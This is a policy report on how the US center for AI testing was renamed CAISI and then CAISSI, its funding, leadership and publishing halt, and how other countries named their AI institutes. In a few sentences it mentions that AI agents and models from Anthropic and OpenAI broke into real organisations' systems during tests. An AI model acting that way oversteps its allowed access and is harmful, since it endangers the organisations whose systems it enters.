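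The center went further in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method borrowed from school exams, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model succeeds is:

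p = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it, and a more able model has a better one. The testers found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results, then converted ability into a points score on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

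DeepSeek reported that its model performed about as well as American models only two months old. There are good reasons to prefer the center's estimate. The center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them are not public, so developers cannot easily prepare for them. On a private test of translating software tools from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The center also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavourable to American companies.

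Still, a gap in months depends heavily on what testers measure. The center gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on cyber skills alone and found that they performed like closed American and other frontier models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was smaller than the one it had measured through most of 2025. The British figure is more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks on hospitals, while the American figure is more relevant to one worried about who leads in AI overall.

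The center's standards work has moved towards adoption too. Under its old name it had drafted guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, has three parts:

- helping industry develop standards for agents, and strengthening American leadership in international standards bodies;
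- supporting open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems;
- research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST's main argument for the initiative was that companies might be slow to adopt agents they could not rely on or connect to other systems. NIST also wanted to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The center planned to meet with businesses about what was holding back their use of AI.

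Of all the center's work, this initiative best fits the words "standards" and "innovation" in its name. But the center also used it to ask the public for advice on agent security, and an agent that follows an attacker's instructions is dangerous as well as bad for business. Some of the center's other guidance has no obvious political purpose. One document recommends better statistics for evaluating AI models, and another covers how organisations monitor systems after release.

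### Did the "core mission" continue?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on technology policy, argued at the time that little important had changed. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to the center's focus on security weaknesses, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models.

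Carson spoke in the week of the announcement, before the center had published anything under its new name, so his claim was a prediction. His group also wanted Congress to give the center more resources, an easier case to make if both parties support the mission.

Some later evidence supports him. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the center test models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Government experts can also take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as it always had.

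The purpose of the agreements did change somewhat. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, the US institute planned to give them safety feedback in cooperation with the UK institute, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The center renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, and the 2026 agreements emphasized national security. The practical difference for a company handing over an unreleased model may be small, since the 2024 tests already focused on cyber and biological dangers.

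Carson was therefore probably right about the testing of American models, although the evidence comes mostly from officials, companies and anonymous sources. He did not foresee how prominent comparisons with China would become, or that loss of control would almost disappear from the center's publications. In Britain, Kyle promised that the work "won't change", but it expanded. The institute did more on loss of control than before and, in its 2025 agenda, added a new line of research on how society copes with AI.

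A firmer judgement is difficult because much of the center's work is unpublished. By May 2026 the center claimed to have completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Its public reports up to then cover only about five: the two joint tests of 2024, two evaluations of DeepSeek models and one of Kimi K2 Thinking. In mid-2026 the administration temporarily stopped it from publishing its assessments. If most of the unpublished evaluations were of American models, as the agreements suggest, the center has shifted towards evaluating Chinese models less than its public reports imply.

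## Why has the US center's name changed again, and who controls it?

The US center got its third name because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By 12 October, news reports were calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its functions stayed the same, but control of it changed that year. The White House removed a director after four days and later asked officials at the center to report to it informally.

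### The order to say "super intelligence"

Trump had used the term "Super Intelligence" a week earlier at the United Nations, where he complained that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He made the term official in Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which is reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in letters, reports and policy documents, and declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The order does not mention the center.

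In the order, Trump justified the new name by saying that today's systems can do far more than scientists imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence". The Hindustan Times suggested another motive, the technology's poor public image. It cited a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter controls on AI and 73% would oppose a new data center in their community. Both explanations could be true, but "superintelligence" is an odd choice for calming the public. Researchers have long used the term for a machine that far surpasses humans at almost everything, and many people fear such a machine.

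Trump defined super intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. Software that recommends films would qualify, so the center's new name does not mean that it now specialises in superhuman machines.

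Agencies quickly began making the change. By 30 September, NIST had updated its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and posted a notice that it was changing its communications "as directed". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports, from internal documents and recordings of meetings, that managers at the space agency NASA pushed staff to make the change so quickly that some employees were worried. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". However, Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the order changes no statute and has no penalties.

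Officials could have satisfied the order with "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but they also added "Advancing" and put "Innovation" before "Standards". They probably did this to keep the acronym almost the same, since CAISSI has just one more letter than CAISI.

The new vocabulary could make it harder for the center to help the US dominate international standards, as Lutnick had told it to do, because existing standards refer to artificial intelligence. The center's staff may have to use different terms in international negotiations than in reports to their own government. Mondaq warns of possible complications if federal terms diverge from those used in international standards, state laws and companies' own rules.

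Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact. The deadline fell in late November, but the order did not require Kratsios to publish his proposal. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most powerful systems, the center's name would then describe something different from AI.

### Did the functions change?

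NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* currently describes the center in an opening clause and six numbered tasks, each of which has a counterpart in Lutnick's June 2025 statement.

| Clause in the current description | Change since June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Serve as industry's main contact in government for "harnessing and securing" commercial systems | "AI" became "SI" |
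| Develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards | "AI" became "SI" |
| Make voluntary agreements and test for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | "AI" became "SI" |
| Compare US and adversary systems, and track foreign adoption and competition | "AI" became "SI" |
| Look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | "AI" became "SI" |
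| Work with defence, energy, homeland security, science policy and intelligence officials | No change of substance |
| Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of standards | "AI" became "SI" |

NIST changed only the words and did not bring the description up to date. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had given the center work on nuclear risks, Chinese censorship and methods of keeping AI under human control, but the list includes none of these. It also still omits loss of control, although by then AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. In late November the page still used the old acronym in a news headline about one of the center's assessments.

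The page is least reliable about who is in charge. It lists the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, as only one of several bodies the center coordinates with. But by the time NIST posted this description, Kratsios reportedly had a much larger role.

### The name that Congress prefers

On 25 June 2026, three months before Trump's order, the House science committee voted unanimously to write the center into law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The acronym would have stayed CAISI. "Security" fits the center's testing better than "standards" does, and it would bring the American name close to the British one.

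The bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would mostly let the center continue its current work while making its position more secure. It also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving the center to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with the center's job of finding dangers.

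The committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress provided $10 million or less for 2026, and would still have to pass a separate law to provide the larger amount. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment and admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

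The low figure seems to reflect a House rule rather than hostility to the center. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure, but according to Transformer, the rule prevented the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending.

In February, two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, had introduced their own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, MeriTalk reported. It would also put the center into law, but is much broader. NIST would have to develop ways to attack and defend AI systems in tests, along with standards for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. The US would form a coalition with its allies on AI standards and exclude China unless it met certain trade conditions. An earlier version passed the Senate's commerce committee in 2024 but went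 no further.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, had split a large package of AI legislation into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none had reached a full House vote. Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

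The Republicans then lost the midterm elections. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed both chambers expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before that date, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*. The version it described would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Vedomosti used the center's 2025 name, so the drafters may have dropped "Security and Innovation", or the newspaper may have used the name its readers knew.

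Both parties backed the center in each chamber. The harder dispute is over the rest of the package, which would override some state AI laws for three years. Trahan was reworking the part on frontier models to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. If lawmakers keep the center in the same package, its legal status will depend on this largely unrelated dispute over state laws. Democrats could pass the center's bill alone in 2027, but they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

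### Who ran the center in 2026?

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, became the center's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns held the job so briefly that the White House was probably not reacting to anything he did in it.

Chris Fall replaced him and inherited a difficult position. When the White House was deciding what to do about Anthropic's Mythos model, Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But the pressure on the Commerce Department to restore access to Anthropic's models came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who had the president's attention.

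Fall resigned after a few months. By November the center had only an acting director, the head of NIST, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This was presumably Arvind Raman, whom a NIST press release in August named as the agency's director. The head of a large agency has little time to run a testing center as well, or to defend it at the White House.

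On 12 October, CNA relayed a report from the news website The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. According to the report, the administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would work under the two men.

A senior Commerce Department official, who had an interest in presenting the arrangement as voluntary, said Lutnick had invited the White House in. A White House official instead blamed coordination problems with the department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI were made. Both officials spoke anonymously, but their accounts agree that the White House was taking a direct part in running the center.

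In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, also anonymous. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Congress can find out who is responsible for an agency from its official structure, but an informal arrangement may leave no document to examine.

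Trump had meanwhile created another body with a claim to direct AI policy. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition;
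- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

The group's four members report to Trump and Wiles. None of them works for the Commerce Department, and the group does not include Kratsios or Cairncross. Trump wanted the group to keep the US ahead in AI and to lead discussions with companies, consumers and religious organisations. It is unclear whether Clayton can give the center instructions.

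The center also has rivals for its technical role. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported that, under a voluntary framework Trump set up in June, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The NSA runs the tests. The center was expected to play an important part in the administration's voluntary testing standards, but it was not given the job of deciding which models count as frontier models, which it might reasonably have expected to get.

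Lutnick formally controls the center through NIST, but the White House has chosen who may lead it and reportedly supervises its staff.

### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do, according to several people familiar with the matter cited by The Wall Street Journal (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A month earlier, the Commerce Department had taken down a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

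Despite the halt, in July the center published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and its joint findings with the UK institute on Kimi K3. It is more likely that the administration made exceptions or relaxed the order for a time than that the order covered only American models. All the model evaluations the center had published since June 2025 were of Chinese models, so an order limited to American ones would have stopped almost nothing that the public could see. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still said the center had stopped publishing its research.

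Secrecy can be justified for some results. A report that explains how to get weapons advice from a chatbot would help people who want to misuse it, and the UK institute withholds much of its work on biology for this reason. But a hospital could still learn from a summary without such details whether a model is good at breaking into computer networks. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Buyers can then compare cars, and manufacturers have a reason to make them safer.

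Publication also lets other researchers check the government's methods, which matters because testing AI agents is still an immature field. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

### Independence or influence?

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued in the Associated Press report that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, was concerned about the White House's priorities. He saw the appointments of Clayton and Michael as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights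 and consumer protection.

The center was never legally independent, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. But NIST's reputation as a technical agency gave it some distance from politics. The center can lose that distance without anyone falsifying a result. Staff who expect unwelcome findings to cause trouble may choose safer subjects or soften their conclusions, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice once the reports are secret.

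Others think the center could gain prominence and money from being closer to Trump. The Mythos episode supports this argument, because the center's tests had little effect on the decision, and even independent technical advice can't protect anyone if it never reaches the people in charge.

Britain's institute is also close to the head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. In July 2026 the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute still publishes critical findings about American models and has disclosed an accident of its own with AI agents.

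An institute can therefore be close to power and still do open, useful work. In the American case, the removal of a director after four days and the order to stop publishing are more worrying. Moving staff to the White House would give the center influence only if officials there wanted to hear bad news, and the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to assume they do.

The government's own tests may also become less important. On the day Trump signed the order on terminology, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. None of these is a government test. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations and hire their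 own evaluators.

### Money and staff

The UK institute has far more money than the center, but published comparisons disagree about how much more. The Associated Press put the UK institute's budget at about eight times the center's, while Transformer put it at almost six times. The estimates differ mainly because the two publications count different money as American funding.

| Source | US funding counted | UK funding as a multiple | UK funding this implies |
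|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Just under $90 million |

Transformer's figure includes half of a $10 million loan that the center receives from a federal technology fund over two years. Both sources therefore put the UK institute's budget at between $80 million and $90 million. The one-eighth figure is better for comparing the two governments' regular funding because it excludes the temporary loan, while Transformer's is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026.

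The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff, and its funding lead is larger still, so it has more money per employee to spend on computing or on grants to outside researchers. The US center has a strong reputation for technical skill, but a few dozen researchers could not thoroughly test every important model, especially when developers release new ones every few weeks.

The House bill would give the center $20 million a year, about a quarter of the British institute's budget, while the $100 million version would put it slightly ahead. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company may want better tests, but a respected federal tester would also help it argue that separate state rules are unnecessary.

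### Why both bodies are easy to rename

Neither the US center nor the UK institute has its own statute. The center's responsibilities are not codified in law, so US lawmakers have written bills to codify them. UK ministers created the institute through a policy decision, Kyle renamed it in a speech, and the prime minister later moved it to another department, none of which required a vote.

NIST's name is set by law. It was the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, when Congress passed an act that renamed it. The name of the center inside NIST is not set by law and has changed twice in less than three years.

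A minister or commerce secretary can change either body's priorities as well as its name, and both did so in 2025. A future government could also close either one without repealing a law. People considering a job there have to take those risks into account, as do companies deciding whether to share an unreleased model.

Congress could settle the US center's name by statute. Trump's order applies only to "non-statutory documents" and only as far as the law permits, so if Congress created a Center for AI Security and Innovation, that would be its legal name even if agencies avoided the word "AI" elsewhere. Congress could also protect the center's work by requiring it to publish its findings or by limiting the president's power to remove its director. A law that only codified the center's existing functions would provide neither protection, and Burns could have lost his job just as quickly under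 such a law.

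## Did other governments drop the word "safety"?

Most other governments did not drop the word. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have kept "Safety" in the names of their institutes, and Australia and Germany used it in the names of new institutes after the UK and the US had dropped it. France and the European Union never used it. However, the international network that links these bodies dropped the word in December 2025.

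### The network's first name

The network began at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when the EU and ten national governments put their names to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They declared a "shared ambition" to build a network that would speed up "the science of AI safety". Their institutes might exchange evaluations, data, and information about models' capabilities and risks. By then the UK, the US, Japan, and Singapore had institutes, and the EU's AI Office had a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council.

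Six months later, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes its aims as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to minimise harm. The members planned to work on research, testing, shared guidance and "inclusion", meaning helping countries at all levels of development to take part.

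The US chaired the network at first, and the agenda of the first meeting went well beyond national security. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated child abuse images and impersonation. Measurement was also part of the network's work from the start. American, British and Singaporean staff had already run a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make things up, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

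### Why the network changed its name

On 9 December 2025, ministers announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members had confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego the week before. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dated the UK institute's statement to Monday, 8 December. The ten members stayed the same, and the UK took on a new role as Network Coordinator.

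To explain the new name, the government cited the group's long-term priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with AI development. It also argued, much as Kyle had in Munich, that testing builds public trust and so helps people adopt AI. These reasons explain why the new name includes "measurement", but not why it leaves out "safety". In Seoul, the same governments had treated AI safety as a science in its own right.

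Another MLex headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, presented the change as part of a trend. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described it as a change of mandate as well as name. The network also had a practical reason to change its name, since by December 2025 at least four of its ten members (the British, American, French and EU bodies) were not called safety institutes. American pressure is also a plausible reason, because Lutnick had told the US center to oppose foreign regulation, but it is unclear who proposed the new name.

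The British and American governments described the network's purpose differently. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted it to make trust "the foundation of progress". Two months later, the US agency NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI was taking part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the center had that name.

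The network's technical work gives better evidence of a real shift. In San Francisco, members had made risk assessment one of three priorities and agreed on six qualities of a good assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility. In February 2026 they published agreed principles and open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. One open question was whether evaluations should use "risk models" at all. These are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm, such as how the ability to answer virology questions might help someone cause an outbreak. Without one, a tester can report that an AI model is capable but not whether its capabilities are a cause for concern.

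A more innocent explanation is that many public benchmarks measure ordinary skills where nobody expects danger. The network's members also still discuss dangerous capabilities. At their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, on matters such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to perform at its best. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an accompanying article in which Canada's institute argued for openness about methods but for withholding sensitive data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The network's focus has moved from reducing harm to measuring well, but good measurement is also useful for reducing harm.

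### The summits changed their titles earlier

The network grew out of a series of international summits, whose titles lost "safety" sooner. The British government called the 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, and concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. The next was the AI Seoul Summit. Leaders there called for cooperation on "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", according to the UK government's copy of the declaration, so safety was now one of three goals. Even so, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* found that the declaration mostly repeated commitments made at Bletchley.

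France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came mainly under trust. The UK and the US refused to sign the summit's declaration, but the title was chosen before that dispute and before Trump's return to office. Leaders were already looking forward to the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before Trump won the election, according to the text of the Seoul Declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

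India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, organised around "people, planet and progress". "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven working themes, alongside others such as jobs, science and access to computing power. The network also met there.

None of the four titles contains "security". The hosts shifted the focus from the dangers of AI towards its uses, and each gave safety a smaller share of a longer agenda. This shift is closer to the American choice of "innovation" than to the British choice of "security". The hosts also had their own reasons for it, since a country that wants to build an AI industry or use AI in farming and health care has more to discuss than the risks of frontier models.

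### Which institutes kept the word?

The table covers every member of the network except Kenya. It also includes India and Germany, which were not members in July 2026. The founding years for Canada, France and the EU office come from the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

| Government | Current name | Founded | "Safety" in the name | Main remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
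| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Kept | Study the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Kept | Develop methods and standards for evaluating AI safety |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Kept | Policy research and model evaluation |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Kept | Research on AI safety and testing |
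| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Kept | Research on safe AI for Indian conditions, through partner institutions |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Kept | Monitor and test AI, and share information on risks and harms |
| Germany | AISI Deutschland | 2026 | Used with "security" | Assess the risks and opportunities of AI models for Germany |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 2025 | Never used | Evaluate AI systems and support regulators |
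| EU | AI Office | 2024 | Never used | Evaluate general-purpose models and enforce the AI Act |
| UK | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Dropped in 2025 | Test frontier models and research their risks |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until autumn 2026 | 2023 | Dropped in 2025 | Test models, compare US and foreign AI, and support standards |

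Only the UK and the US, which founded the first institutes, renamed theirs. France created INESIA on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle's speech in Munich, so it was not copying him. Four French public bodies already had the expertise, and Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's purpose as bringing such bodies together.

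Australia is the clearest evidence that governments did not generally abandon the word. It joined the network in 2024 without an institute, and when it later created one, it used "safety" in the name even though the UK and the US had both dropped it. In May 2026 Australia and the UK signed an agreement, announced in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, under which their institutes will share research and may exchange staff despite their different names. According to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*, the Australian institute's remit includes "harms" as well as capabilities and risks, which could cover more than attacks and weapons.

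British wording still spreads in small ways. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) described the July meeting in Seoul as one of "AI Security Institutes", although most of the national institutes there had "Safety" in their names. Governments outside the UK and the US more often use both "safety" and "security". In September 2026, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Finland, Norway and the European Commission warned of "serious risks to safety and security" from frontier models, according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*.

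### When one word means both

Counting names in English can mislead because some languages use one word for both safety and security, such as the German *Sicherheit*. When Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, English-language writers translated the name in different ways. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) used "security", while *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) used both words. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* used "Safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence.

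Germany's institute has both "safety" and "security" in its name, in English. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reports that the institute started work on 31 August as AISI Deutschland, in which "SI" stands for "Security and Safety Institute". Two existing agencies divide the work between them in the same way. The federal cybersecurity office handles "security", which means protecting AI systems and their data from attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency, a regulator, handles "safety", which covers unintended faults, such as a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray. In June, dpa's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* gave a more everyday example of a safety fault, a system that suggests a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film.

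This division may be hard to maintain. dpa-AFX pointed out that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real companies' systems during tests, which does not fall clearly on either side. The scope of the German institute is also unsettled. Pralle and colleagues note that the council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while ministers have since promised a broader institute.

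The French words *sûreté* and *sécurité* do not correspond neatly to "safety" and "security". *Sécurité* can mean protection from attack, but *sécurité routière* is road safety. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* translated "AI Safety Institutes" as *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*, while the government chose *sécurité* for INESIA. "Security" in the English version of INESIA's name is therefore weak evidence that France was avoiding "safety".

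Japan avoided the problem by borrowing the English word. Its institute's Japanese name spells "safety" phonetically as *sēfuti*. The name appears in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), an article about the first joint technical workshop between the Japanese and Korean institutes, held in October 2026.

### Does a name predict a remit?

Canada kept "safety" and France never used it, so comparing their institutes is a fair test of whether names reflect the work. If they did, the Canadian institute would focus more on accidents and social harms, and France's INESIA would focus more on attackers.

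In October 2026 Canada and the UK announced a "renewed AI security partnership" between their institutes, building on a 2024 "Science of AI Safety Partnership". An institute with "security" in its name could do all of the work in the new agreement. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on common security standards and share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. They will also exchange findings on frontier models and consider coordinating their tests.

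The announcement's British origin may explain some of its vocabulary. Canadian ministers still speak of safety. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested an international AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the proposed body a "technology stability board", which includes neither "safety" nor "security". When asked about Trump's plan to rename AI itself, Solomon said Canadians were "not enthusiastic at all about renaming things" and cared about the substance.

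INESIA has a broader remit than most safety institutes, although its membership and leadership make it look like a security body. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is one of its four members, and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security helps to lead it, according to LNE (2025), the national measurement laboratory, which is another member. *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview published by Inria, the computer science institute that leads INESIA's research, says that INESIA "does not address only the security challenges of AI". INESIA covers any system that the EU's AI Act regulates, not just the most advanced models, and will develop ways to test whether systems are reliable, robust and transparent as the Act requires.

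Those requirements include checking the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, for bias. INESIA could therefore end up working on bias, which the UK institute gave up when it adopted the word "security". In the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the French government presented INESIA as a way to "create trust" in AI and called it a first in Europe. That is true only if Europe excludes the UK, which already had an institute.

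In this comparison, the law is a better guide to a body's remit than its name. INESIA has a wide scope because the AI Act does, and the Canadian institute works closely with the UK on security because the two countries are already intelligence partners. The EU's AI Office has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, but it can enforce the AI Act against developers, a power that neither the UK institute nor the US center has ever had.

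## What do "safety" and "security" mean in this dispute?

People who argue about the renamings use "safety" in at least four ways. Engineers mean keeping the risk of harm, whatever its cause, to a level society accepts. Many AI alignment researchers mean preventing catastrophe and loss of control. Civil society groups often mean protecting people from discrimination and other harms AI already causes. National security officials mean protecting people from enemies and criminals who use AI. A critic and a defender of the new names can therefore agree about what an institute does and still disagree about whether it works on safety.

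### Four meanings of "safety"

The engineers' definition of safety is older than the debate about frontier models. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and a risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given setting, based on society's current values. A ladder can therefore be safe even though people sometimes fall off it. Standards writers also have to consider misuse that a supplier can reasonably foresee, and users who face greater risk because of their age or health.

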